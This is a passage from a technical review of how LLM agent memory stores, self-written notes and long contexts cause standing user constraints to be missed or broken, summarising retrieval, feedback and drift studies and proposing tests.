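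Some notes may also interfere much more often than others. *When Memories Collide*, a study presented at ICLR 2026, tested agents on a stream of tasks whose subject area changed, so memories that had helped earlier could interfere with new work. A minority of stored items caused most of the interference. The study's remedy included a record of how often each item had interfered, and in follow-up experiments with a different model, this record contributed more than how the system encoded memories. The study measured task accuracy, but if the pattern extends to constraints, a few broadly worded notes could outrank an instruction for many different requests, while most notes never would.

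The figure of 0.05 is invented and probably too low for the hardest cases. In *Causal Memory Policy*, about 48% of the other memories in the store scored higher than a typical memory that Mem0 missed. In the InMind example about cold medicines, 22% scored higher than the missed memory. Both percentages come from failed searches, so they overstate the proportion for an average memory.

### Notes in the vocabulary of the work

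The notes in the Lisbon store and the request for a planning update come from the same weeks of work. Both mention handovers, client calls and June because the user was dealing with these things. She wrote her instruction on day 1, before most of these words had come up in the conversation.

A-MEM can strengthen this effect because it encodes the model's keywords, tags and description together with the original text. A note that says only "Ana takes the Porto account" might get the keywords "handover", "client coverage" and "June schedule", which bring it closer to a request for a planning update. Labels could also make the constraint easier to retrieve if the model chose "confidential" and "applies to messages to the team". But Xu and colleagues use keywords to capture key concepts and tags to categorise a note, so "Lisbon" and "relocation" seem more likely.

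Xu and colleagues also plotted the embeddings from two LoCoMo dialogues. A-MEM's notes formed more coherent clusters when the system linked notes and revised older ones than when it did neither. This is weak evidence that notes on one subject group together, because a two-dimensional plot of two dialogues leaves out most of the information in the embeddings. Such grouping is the kind of dependence that makes the percentages above inaccurate. The plots do not show that the notes move closer to the user's requests.

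Research on document search has also reported that neural retrievers can rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, an effect called source bias. If this carried over to short notes in a memory store, the model's own notes would have an additional advantage over the user's words. The wording mechanism works without source bias, since a message in which the user herself described the June handover would also score higher for the planning update than her day-1 instruction.

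*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests misleading resemblance more directly. It introduces TraceRetain, a method for choosing which memories an agent keeps. In one experiment, the researchers added records of failed attempts to the memory store that were close to the agent's queries in embedding space. They compared the precision of TraceRetain, a store that keeps everything, and a store that deletes its oldest entries first. Precision is the share of the five retrieved memories that are relevant.

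| What the store keeps | Mean similarity, polluted store | Precision, clean store, % | Precision, polluted store, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.87 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| The newest entries | 0.81 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| Entries chosen by TraceRetain-CEM | 0.82 | 16.9 | 16.6 |

Keeping every entry gave the highest mean similarity in the polluted store, but precision fell by more than a third. A developer who monitored only similarity scores would have thought the search was working especially well. TraceRetain-CEM, one of two versions of the method, retrieved entries that were slightly less similar but kept its precision almost unchanged, because it gives less weight to failed and redundant entries.

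Store size alone did not cause the problem, since the store that kept everything had the highest precision when it was clean. In the polluted store, deleting the oldest entries was much worse than keeping everything. In the Lisbon case, it would remove the day-1 instruction before any of the handover notes.

The experiment is synthetic, and its pollution consists of failed attempts. The handover notes are accurate and useful, so nothing marks them as pollution. The experiment is still relevant to them because it shows that a memory can have a high similarity score but a low chance of being the one the agent needs. Accurate notes might crowd out an instruction in the same way. This is an inference, but the similarity scores in TriggerBench and InMind make it plausible.

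### How A-MEM builds and follows links

A-MEM, designed by Xu and colleagues, bases its organisation on the Zettelkasten, a method of connecting small paper or digital notes by cross-references. Each A-MEM note holds the original text, the model's commentary, the embedding, a timestamp and a list of linked notes.

To link a new note $m_n$, the system compares its embedding with every stored embedding and collects the nearest ones:

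$$\mathcal{M}^{n}_{\text{near}} = \{m_j \mid \operatorname{rank}(s_{n,j}) \le k\}$$

Here $m_j$ is a stored note and $s_{n,j}$ is its cosine similarity to the new one. The model reads the new note alongside these candidates and chooses which to connect to it. It can find connections that similarity alone would miss, but only among these candidates, which were selected by similarity.

The system then revises the older notes, a step that Xu and colleagues call memory evolution. For each neighbour, the model decides whether to change the description, keywords or tags in light of the new note. Any changes replace the earlier versions, but the neighbour's original text stays the same.

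Retrieval begins with the usual top-k search. The paper's formula covers only this step, but according to the caption of its architecture diagram, the system also retrieves notes linked to the ones it finds.

According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, the released code calls the model twice for each new memory, once to construct the note and once to handle both linking and evolution. Retrieval uses embedding search and link-following without calling the model, so the model can't consider at that stage whether an old instruction applies to the new request.

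In the Lisbon case, the model might write "Handover needed because of the move to Lisbon" on day 9. The day-1 instruction also concerns the move, so it is probably among the nearest notes, and the model can link the two. By day 18, the store holds many notes on the handover. When the model writes "Who covers client calls from June", the nearest notes are all about the handover, so the instruction is no longer a candidate for a link. Crowding out can therefore begin when the model writes its notes, before the user makes a request to which the instruction applies. This follows from the algorithm, but Xu and colleagues don't test it.

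### When linked notes displace other notes

Whether linked notes displace a user's constraint from the results depends on how the software counts them. An outside reviewer of A-mem-sys, a library from Xu and colleagues, found two search functions. One returns notes ranked by similarity, and the other also includes their linked neighbours, up to a total of $k$ notes. The review doesn't establish whether neighbours can replace direct matches.

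If the system adds linked notes on top of the $k$ direct matches, the linked notes make the context longer but displace nothing. If both share one limit and the direct matches go in first, linked notes fill only the places left empty. Linked notes displace direct matches only if the system puts a note's neighbours ahead of lower-ranked matches, as the calculation with three linked notes in five places assumes.

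Under that arrangement, a linked note can displace an instruction that scores higher. Suppose four project notes outscore the Lisbon instruction, which has a similarity of 0.41 and would take the fifth and last place if the system ranked by similarity alone. The store also holds a list of clients' phone numbers with a similarity of 0.30. The list is linked to the note on client calls, so the system inserts it straight after that note and drops the instruction.

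Other memory systems that store notes in a graph face the same choice. If a search finds five notes and each has four links, following every link once can add 20 notes. Following three links from each of those can add 60 more, though in practice many links would lead to the same notes. The system therefore needs a rule for choosing which notes to keep. If it keeps those most similar to the request, the constraint is again judged by the measure on which it ranked low. If it keeps those with the most links, a note at the centre of the current project has an advantage over an instruction that the user gave once.

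Links can also help a model retrieve a standing instruction. If the day-9 note links to the day-1 instruction, a search for the planning update can find the note, which scores 0.69, and follow the link to the instruction, which would have scored too low to be retrieved by itself. This works even if only one of the retrieved notes leads to the instruction.

Evolution could also help. When notes about the handover arrive, the model might add "June handover" to the instruction's keywords, which would make the instruction more similar to later planning requests. It might equally describe the instruction as background to the move and obscure the fact that it forbids something. The reviewed library also delays any effect on search, because it updates the neighbours' descriptions and tags but keeps using their old embeddings until the system rebuilds the index.

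The benchmark results are consistent with links sometimes helping and sometimes harming retrieval. A-MEM beat the best plain embedding retrieval by only about six of the 401 questions on LoCoMo-Plus, and did clearly worse than plain embedding retrieval on the positive tasks of TriggerBench. A-MEM adds the model's commentary as well as links, so neither comparison isolates the effect of links.

Xu and colleagues come closer in an experiment that removes parts of A-MEM. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. On LoCoMo questions that require combining several facts, F1 was 24.55 without links or evolution, 31.24 with links alone, and 45.85 with both. Links evidently help a system collect facts that belong together. They help a constraint only if the model has connected it to the notes retrieved for later requests, and it is still an inference that linked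 notes displace constraints.

### Notes that shape later notes

A note in the context influences the model's answer. The system may then save that answer, or a summary of it, as another note that resembles future requests of the same kind. This feedback is the best measured of the four mechanisms.

Xiong and colleagues studied this in three agents that store earlier tasks with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. EHRAgent writes code that answers questions about patients' records and retrieves four examples per task. AgentDriver plans a car's path and retrieves one example, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices and retrieves three. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

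The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. It is useful when the old output was right and harmful when it was wrong, so they compared four rules for what the agent may save. The first kept a fixed store of only correct examples, the second saved everything, the third let a language model decide, and the fourth, a strict rule, simulated human review by comparing each output with the correct answer.

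| What the agent saves | EHRAgent, % correct | AgentDriver, % successful | CIC-IoT agent, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| What a model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| What passes the strict check | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Saving everything did worse than saving nothing, although the difference was negligible for the CIC-IoT agent. EHRAgent was more than twice as accurate with its strictly checked store as with its fixed store, even though the checked store ended with 1,012 records, about ten times as many. Accuracy on these tasks therefore depends on whether the self-generated records are right, and a large number of them is not harmful in itself.

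To see how errors spread, Xiong and colleagues ran AgentDriver again with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored outputs with correct paths. A gap between the two runs appeared immediately, then widened for the stores that saved everything or relied on a model's approval, as would happen if errors in old outputs led to errors in new ones.

In the version published at ACL in July 2026, Xiong and colleagues add that some executions that seem correct have limited or even misleading value as examples. The day-20 planning update would be such a case. It is accurate and well organised, and it fulfils the request. But the next request for a planning update will be almost identical to the last, so if the system saves this update, the model may copy the explanation about Lisbon along with the layout.

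The same tendency could protect the user. If the first planning update leaves out the move, perhaps because the store was still small enough for the search to return her instruction, later updates may follow that example even if the search no longer returns the instruction. Feedback tends to preserve what earlier answers did, so a breach early in the work could have more lasting effects than one at the end. This is an inference, since Xiong and colleagues measured only similarity and task performance.

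### Errors that return in new notes

Deleting a bad note may not remove its influence. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distinguish ordinary reuse of a mistaken note from what they call error reproduction, in which a mistaken rule affects how the agent carries out a task and the system saves a record of that task. The model can later draw lessons from this record and write the same mistake into a new rule, even if the original rule is gone.

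In the Lisbon case, a model might summarise several updates as "Planning updates explain the reason for each change." If the user complains and the developer deletes this rule, the model can infer it again from the old updates, which are still in the store.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested ways of storing experience with three language models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (simulated online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simulated elementary science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its store of experience and measured its success on separate tasks.

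Averaged over the nine combinations, agents that retrieved full records of earlier tasks succeeded in 53.5% of cases, compared with 49.0% for agents that retrieved only their own rules and summaries and 49.3% for agents that retrieved both. The best design reached 59.9%. It kept the full records, let the model write guidance for the current task when this seemed worthwhile, and discarded the guidance afterwards.

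A further comparison kept the guidance and changed only what happened to it after the task.

| Model and benchmark | Success when the guidance is discarded, % | Success when it is saved, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Saving the guidance made the agents worse in all four settings, and the loss for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld was very large. Self-written notes can therefore do harm when they persist, but error reproduction may not be the reason, because saved notes can also mislead the agent directly or take up room in the context.

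The evidence for reproduction itself is weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged rules associated with lower success, then checked whether rules derived from tasks that used flagged rules were more likely to be flagged too. This was true in most of the six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But the group sizes are missing, and retrieval may have sent some rules to harder tasks, so the association could have other causes.

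Two smaller experiments suggest that incorrect content is only part of the problem. On 30 tasks from the AppWorld benchmark, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 23% without any stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It therefore completed about one fewer task with wrong skills than with none. In the other experiment, GPT-5.5 checked each new skill on WebShop before the system saved it. This raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. When the researchers added the approved skills to the design that discards its guidance, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Notes that pass a quality check can still make an agent worse, although the experiment doesn't show whether they displaced something better.

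### Scores that overrate the model's own work

Some systems score each memory by how well the task went. In ordinary use, nobody supplies the correct answer, so the same model or a related one often assigns the score. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) describe a resulting failure, which they call the Echo Gap, in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*.

Let $r_i$ be the grade the model gives to memory $i$, and $U_i$ its true value, with 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. The model's bias is $b_i = r_i - U_i$. Let $n_i$ be the number of times the memory influences a later task. The Echo Gap exists when

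$$E[b_i \mid U_i = 0] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(b_i, n_i \mid U_i = 0) > 0$$

The left-hand condition means that the model gives its wrong answers grades that are too high on average. The right-hand condition means that later tasks most often use the wrong answers with the most inflated grades.

Asadolahi and colleagues prove that inflated grades can increase the influence of wrong memories in two ways. If the system ranks memories by grade, raising the grade of wrong memories from 0 to $b$ can multiply their influence by up to $e^{b/T}$, where a smaller $T$ makes the ranking favour high grades more strongly. With invented values of $b = 0.5$ and $T = 0.25$, the maximum increase is about 7.4-fold. If the system ranks by similarity alone, inflated grades don't change what it retrieves, but the model may see the grade beside a wrong memory and rely on that memory more.

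A more capable grader doesn't necessarily solve this. In the stores that Asadolahi and colleagues examined, such graders agreed better with the truth but still tended to err in the same places as the model that had done the work. The researchers argue that correction needs evidence that isn't prone to the same errors, such as the result of running a program or looking up a source.

The LUCID method uses evidence of this kind to lower inflated grades. On BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries, it raised accuracy to 56.9%, compared with 54.0% for an agent that graded itself and 52.4% for one without memory. Even self-graded memory therefore improved accuracy on this benchmark, and correcting the grades added a modest further gain.

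The problem is harder when the user has set a constraint. A grader that doesn't see the day-1 instruction has no basis for marking down a planning update that mentions Lisbon. Even a perfect judge of the task would approve the update, because it is accurate and does what the user asked in that message. The strict check used by Xiong and colleagues could approve it too, unless the correct answer used for comparison took the constraint into account.

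### Testing notes against instructions

None of the experiments described above puts a user's standing instructions and a model's own notes in the same store and measures which ones the search returns. *More Memory, Worse Agents* has the closest design, because some of its agents retrieve both task records and self-written rules within a shared limit on context. Those agents did worse than agents with task records alone in seven of the nine combinations. But neither kind of memory is an instruction from a user, and the published success rates don't show which items were crowded out.

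A suitable experiment could start with a hundred standing constraints and, after several weeks of simulated work, trigger each one with a request that doesn't mention it. The researchers would keep the requests, encoder and number of places the same and change one property of the memory store at a time. For every request, they would record the constraint's rank, whether it reached the context, and whether the answer broke it.

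| Mechanism | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Increase the notes from 20 to 200 with the same mix of subjects | The search returns the constraint less often |
| Wording | Rewrite the notes with the same facts but little vocabulary from the requests | The search returns the constraint more often |
| Links | Stop following links and give their places to direct matches | The search returns the constraint more often |
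| Feedback | Stop saving the model's answers and notes based on them | Fewer breaches repeat an earlier breach |

Stopping the system from saving answers would also reduce the number of notes, so the experiment would have to add other notes to keep the total constant. Comparing the model's notes with notes in the user's own words would show whether it matters who wrote them. If the search omitted the constraint just as often with the user's notes, the problem would be the amount of text on the current subject, and telling the system to prefer the user's words over the model's would solve only part of it.

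The researchers would also need a run in which the constraint is in the context for every request, whatever its retrieval rank. If the model still breaks the constraint in that run, crowding out can't be the cause. Without this run, the researchers could blame the notes for failures that would have happened even with an empty memory store.

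## Drift while the constraint is still in the context

A model can break a constraint even when the constraint is in its context. Retrieving the constraint more reliably does not prevent these breaches, so the more common they are, the smaller the share of drift that comes from crowding out.

Measuring them requires an exact definition of drift. For a constraint $c$ and a trigger at step $t$, let $b_t$ be 1 if the model's response obeys the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The compliance rate at step $t$ is

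$$C(t) = P(b_t = 1 \mid c \text{ is active and applies at step } t)$$

Constraint drift has occurred between an early step $s$ and a later step $t$ if $C(t) < C(s)$ for comparable triggers. If the triggers aren't comparable, the rate could fall just because the later requests are harder. The Lisbon update on day 20 is a breach, but showing drift would require showing that the model would have kept the secret more often if the user had made the same request on day 2.

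*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which tests how well models keep to a brief while developing ideas, also defines constraint drift as a decline over turns. However, it counts every answer that stretches or violates a hard constraint as drift, even the first. The benchmark includes a single-turn condition and a six-turn condition in which the user just says "Continue", and comparing the two comes closer to measuring decline.

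### Four routes to a breach

| Route | What happens | Test | Result that points to this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed retrieval | The constraint is in the memory store, but the search doesn't return it | Add the constraint to the context by hand and repeat the request | The constraint was absent, and adding it prevents the breach |
| Compaction loss | A summary replaces the text that held the constraint and leaves it out | Compare the context before and after compaction, then put the original words back | The constraint vanishes at the summary, and restoring it prevents the breach |
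| Fading | The constraint stays in the context but has less effect as the session continues | Repeat the constraint beside the request | The constraint was present, but repeating it prevents the breach |
| Outweighing | The constraint is in the context, but other memories there favour an answer that breaks it | Replace those memories with unrelated text of the same length | The breach disappears, although the constraint hasn't changed |

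Diagnosis has to start from a log of the exact text the model received. Checking the memory store isn't enough, because in the Lisbon case the store still held the day-1 instruction word for word.

If the constraint is missing from the log, a fair test of retrieval requires restoring it where the search would have put it, among the other retrieved memories. Placing it right before the request would make it one of the last things the model reads, which may give it more influence than it would have had among those memories.

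Outweighing is harder to recognise. If the search does return the Lisbon instruction, along with four notes recording that the team keeps asking about the handover and would like an explanation, the model might still give one. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar scene, in which a user refuses a suggestion to write a report. The system infers that the user is tired but that the report is important, and treats the refusal as a reason to find a better strategy. Its inferences then stay in the context, where the system can use them in the next round. The scene illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

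Several causes can also contribute to the same breach. A failed search might leave a constraint out of the context once, and the answer that breaks the constraint then stays in the context as an example. *Models Recall What They Violate* uses the term "lock-in" for drift that persists after a correction. Because of lock-in, restoring the constraint might not help even when a failed search caused the original breach. It is therefore safer to run the tests on a copy of the session from just before the first breach.

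A late breach may also mean that the model never followed the constraint. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of programming with AI assistance, uses a four-turn test to rule this out. The user asks for a shopping-cart module, then tells the model to store all amounts of money as whole numbers of the smallest currency unit. The user next makes an unrelated request for a function that lists the three most expensive items, and finally asks for the complete module. A trial counts only if the code obeyed the rule right after the user stated it.

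The routes determine how much better retrieval can achieve. Let $p$ be the probability that the constraint is in the context when a trigger arrives, $v_{\text{in}}$ the breach rate when it is there, and $v_{\text{out}}$ the breach rate when it isn't. The overall breach rate is

$$V = p\,v_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,v_{\text{out}}$$

Perfect retrieval would raise $p$ to 1 and reduce $V$ to $v_{\text{in}}$. With invented values of $p = 0.2$, $v_{\text{out}} = 0.5$ and $v_{\text{in}} = 0.1$, breaches would fall from 42% to 10%, so perfect retrieval would prevent about three quarters of them. If $v_{\text{in}}$ were 0.4 instead, breaches would fall only from 48% to 40%.

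### Changed instructions and random errors

If the Lisbon user writes on day 30 that the assistant can tell her team about the move, mentioning it to them on day 31 doesn't violate her earlier instruction. Anyone measuring drift therefore has to compare each answer with the constraints in force at that moment. This is easy when the user explicitly revokes a constraint, but harder if she just asks for an email telling her team about the move. She has probably lifted the ban, but an assistant could reasonably check with her before sending the email.

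Models can also become less reliable when the user changes the instructions. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of conversations of up to 50 turns, compliance often fell more sharply after the user replaced earlier constraints than after the first turn. Models also followed constraints less reliably when the user added them one at a time than when the user gave them all at once. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by up to 12% over the conversation in three of the benchmark's conditions, including the one with replacements.

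An outdated constraint can also mislead a diagnosis. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models on five scenarios in which users revoked or updated a rule. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 answers. When also given an outdated list of active constraints, they followed the old rule in 26 of 35, and with an updated list they never did. Someone who restores a constraint by hand without noticing that the user has withdrawn it may therefore mistake obedience to the old rule for a successful repair.

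Random error can look like drift as well. Suppose a model breaks a constraint in 10% of the answers where it applies, however long the session has lasted, and each answer is independent of the others. Over 20 such answers, the chance of at least one breach is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. In about 23% of such sessions, the first ten answers are clean and at least one of the next ten breaks the constraint. A user would conclude that the model had forgotten the instruction, even though the breach rate never changed. To distinguish drift from random error, a tester has to repeat comparable requests many times at an early and a late point in the session.

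### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model investigates a fault in a fictional web application. At turn 2, it reads a policy with eight formatting rules. Three require an opening label, a closing tag and an incident number. The other five forbid bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, and software checks the answer against all eight rules.

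Mistral Large 3 followed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, although the policy was in its context throughout and nobody had asked it to break a rule. It included the incident number every time, so a supervisor who checked only for that would have missed the violations.

The paper's title generalises from this contrast between one prohibition and one requirement. Gamage recorded a separate rate for each rule in four models. The table averages those rates within each group of rules, using only the runs without added material.

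| Model | Prohibitions obeyed at turns 5, 16 and 25, % | Requirements obeyed at turns 5, 16 and 25, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 95, 80, 71 | 100, 98, 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92, 85, 79 | 82, 80, 78 |
| Nemotron 120B | 95, 91, 91 | 46, 92, 96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

Only Mistral Large 3 clearly shows the asymmetry. Qwen 3.5 obeyed the two groups of rules about equally often by turn 25, because it frequently left out the closing tag. Nemotron did badly on the requirements at first and then improved, and Gemma broke no rules in these runs.

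Most of the decline in compliance with the prohibitions comes from the ban on bullet points and, for Mistral, the ban on code blocks. Models obeyed the ban on "however" in at least 90% of trials at every depth. A long incident summary gives a model many occasions to use a list but little reason to use that word. Gamage rated the bullet-point and incident-number rules as equally hard and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the gap. But repeating a fixed string that already appears in all the earlier answers seems easier than avoiding a habitual layout.

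The results are a reason for concern about the Lisbon instruction, which is also a prohibition, but they don't measure the risk. Gamage notes that nobody has tested whether compliance with meaningful prohibitions, such as a ban on revealing credentials, declines at the same rate as compliance with these formatting rules.

### Why a constraint might fade

Gamage's explanation is based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so weight given to new text is unavailable to old text. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token rule would get 1.9% of it in a context of 2,639 tokens (the average at turn 5) and 0.4% in one of 12,623 tokens. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but the total is still fixed. This may weaken prohibitions more than other rules because the model has to suppress a habit in every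 answer.

The idea goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), which linked instruction instability to a decline in attention to the instructions and proposed artificially increasing that attention. *SysBench* (2024), a test of how well models follow a developer's standing instructions, found a strong correlation between the share of attention those instructions receive and compliance with them. A correlation can't establish the cause, and Gamage used commercial services that don't reveal attention weights, so the explanation remains a hypothesis in Gamage's study.

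Imitation is another possible explanation. Each answer with the incident number gives the model an example to copy, whereas an answer without bullet points doesn't show that the model avoided them. Once a bullet point appears, later answers can copy it. Xiong and colleagues measured a similar tendency in agents to repeat their stored outputs. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate imitation from fading. A suitable test would replace the model's earlier answers with compliant ones and then repeat the final request.

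*SysBench* includes an experiment of roughly this kind. Correct earlier answers improved compliance in conversations where each turn depended on the last, but when the turns were independent, the difference was about the size of random variation. So imitation seems to matter in some conversations, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

Gamage also tested whether the amount of text matters. In one set of runs, the model received about 10,000 extra tokens describing 20 cloud-computing tools. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B received slightly longer, neutral descriptions instead. These padding controls reproduced only 38% of the extra failures in Gemini and none in Llama, so content mattered more than length in these two models.

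The padding controls provide little evidence about prohibitions in particular, because Gamage has no separate records for each rule in these two models. The controls didn't include Mistral Large 3, whose results with the cloud tools don't fit a simple account of dilution either. Adding the tool descriptions lowered its compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 73% to 50%, but by turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without them.

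Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance falls below half, which means within 10 turns for Mistral and 7 for Qwen. Gamage states in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no trial of it in the paper. The limit is also lenient, because about half of the answers already break the rule by then.

If repetition works, retrieval could reduce fading as well as omission. In Gamage's trials, the policy stayed at turn 2 while the conversation grew. A memory system that finds a constraint inserts it again with each request, usually close to the request. Mistral's breach rate of 67% at turn 16 may therefore overestimate $v_{\text{in}}$ for a system that retrieves the constraint every time.

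### Rules a model can restate but breaks

Zhu and Yuan's study provides some evidence on reminders. It introduces the term "state integrity collapse" for when a model can still state a constraint but no longer applies it. Its benchmark covers five types of constraint: numbers (such as a word limit), formats (a numbered list of exactly three items), personas (a Victorian letter writer who avoids contractions), remembered facts, and logical rules (never recommend anything above $50).

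Each conversation contains one constraint, followed by related requests that don't repeat it. The researchers tested the models after 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12 turns. Their main measure, strict joint retention, is the share of answers that satisfy both the current request and the constraint. After every failure, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to list its active constraints, so that the question wouldn't remind the model of the constraint in the original.

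| Model | Strict joint retention, % | Failures in 125 tests | Failures in which the model could restate the constraint | Full recoveries after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4-6 | 90.4 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
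| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 62.4 | 47 | 43 | 25 |

The models could restate the constraint in 70 of the 79 failures, or 88.6%. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounts for 47 of the failures, but without it the share is still 84.4%. Zhu and Yuan conclude that a model that can recover an instruction's text won't necessarily follow it.

Models sometimes failed in the main test, but they drifted very little. Average retention was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini fell from 64% to 54%, but with about 25 tests at each depth, the difference is only two or three answers. Declines were clearer in a smaller test of longer conversations, where GPT-5.4 fell to 82.5% and Gemini to 32.5% by turn 50.

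Some of the later failures may not be due to fading. In a separate check at turn 50, the other six models restated every numerical constraint correctly but obeyed only 79.2% of them. All five breaches involved counting something in the answer itself, and a model can miscount words even when it is attending fully to the limit.

Other results in the paper make the 88.6% figure less certain. An answer that obeys the constraint but handles the current request badly still fails strict joint retention. When Zhu and Yuan scored the two separately in a sample of 70 answers, 30 failed the joint measure, but only 13 of them broke the constraint. The model could restate the constraint in 3 of those 13 cases, a much lower rate than the earlier 70 in 79. The sample is small, though, and a model that doesn't restate a constraint may still be able to, since in one case Claude-Sonnet-4-6 refused to state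 a constraint that it was obeying.

The reminder results bear more directly on retrieval. After each failure, the researchers restated the constraint and told the model to resume full compliance. The model fully recovered in 49 of 79 cases, or 62%. Some of these answers might have improved on a second attempt anyway, and a reminder marked as urgent is more forceful than an ordinary item in a list of memories. If the figure is roughly right, though, presenting the constraint again, as pinning does, fixes more than half of the failures that happen while it is already in the context.

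### Long coding sessions

The conversations above are short and artificial, whereas *ContextEcho* uses 57 real coding sessions of 28 to 2,484 user turns. The researchers copy a session at different points and ask the model a question in the copy, so that the question can't affect the rest of the original session. They compare the answer with one the model gives after meaningless filler of the same length. Typical questions are what the model's favourite programming language is and whether it gets tired of fixing bugs. Another model rates from 0 to 3 how far the answer keeps to the usual manner of an AI assistant.

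After material from one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and became slightly smaller later, whereas a gradual loss of attention to early instructions would be expected to make it grow. Compaction changed the shift by an average of only 0.03 points. Unrelated sessions and shuffled text from real ones produced comparable shifts, so the effect seems to come from working material in general rather than from particular memories.

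The size of the shift is uncertain because the five judge models in a follow-up check disagreed even about its direction. The questions also measure tone, so a model that names a favourite language hasn't necessarily become worse at keeping a secret.

One part of the benchmark tests something closer to a constraint. After the coding session, the user asks for a single command with no introduction and no formatting. Four Anthropic models often broke this rule, and several models from other companies followed it but wrote far more than they did when the same request followed filler. The instruction was in the request itself, so neither retrieval nor distance could explain the breaches. They suggest that $v_{\text{in}}$ can be well above zero even when a system delivers the constraint at the right moment. Newer models had less trouble with strict formats.

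*ContextEcho* also tests a short exchange of about 78 tokens that reminds the model that it is an AI assistant and shows the desired format. This restored the usual manner in nearly all models. On four other output formats, it raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo with the same structure and no mention of the persona worked just as well. Any interruption might improve the next answer, so a careful test of restoring a constraint by hand would compare the restored constraint with an irrelevant message of the same length and form.

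### Failures of retrieval and failures of use

Yuan and colleagues report the most favourable evidence for better retrieval: changing only the search method moved their average accuracy on LoCoMo from 57.1% to 77.2%. They counted a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if the system hadn't supplied enough information, and as a use failure if at least one relevant memory was in the context.

Across the nine combinations of storage and search methods, retrieval failures made up 11% to 46% of all questions and use failures 4% to 8%. Retrieval failures accounted for 61% to 91% of the wrong answers. Better search could not fix all of them, because the category also includes cases in which the system never stored the necessary detail. But some use failures may really be retrieval failures, because the search may have found only one of two memories that a question required.

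The use-failure rate barely changed when the search improved, so GPT-5-mini, the model in the study, usually gave the right answer once it had the right information. But the study's questions were factual, and the retrieved memory contained the answers. In the Lisbon case, the model has to leave out something that the rest of its context makes natural to mention. The 4% to 8% use-failure rate for factual recall is therefore a poor estimate of $v_{\text{in}}$ for a prohibition.

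*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a tool that watches for drift in coding agents. Wang argues that memory systems such as Mem0, Letta and A-MEM all assume that a model will honour a memory once it is in the context, and that this assumption fails systematically over long sessions.

Wang argues for this claim but doesn't test it. In the closest experiment, six models answered 20 requests that invited bad practice, with and without an alert naming the bad habit each request resembled. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.830 without the alert and 0.840 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resistance to invented claims about earlier agreements improved from 0.800 to 0.871, but this was one of four measures, and the result might not remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

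The experiment shows that adding relevant text to the context may change very little, but not that models ignore a user's retrieved instructions. The alerts were automatic warnings, the requests weren't part of long sessions, and the models already behaved well without the alerts. Zhu and Yuan's results support a weaker version of Wang's claim, that some models often fail to apply a constraint in their context and others rarely fail to.

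*Nautilus Compass* also has the same weakness as similarity search. It issues alerts based on the cosine similarity between the user's request and short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. A request for a planning update doesn't resemble a description of revealing a secret, so the tool would probably not issue an alert in the Lisbon case, just as the search left out the instruction.

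## Summaries that keep the task and drop the constraint

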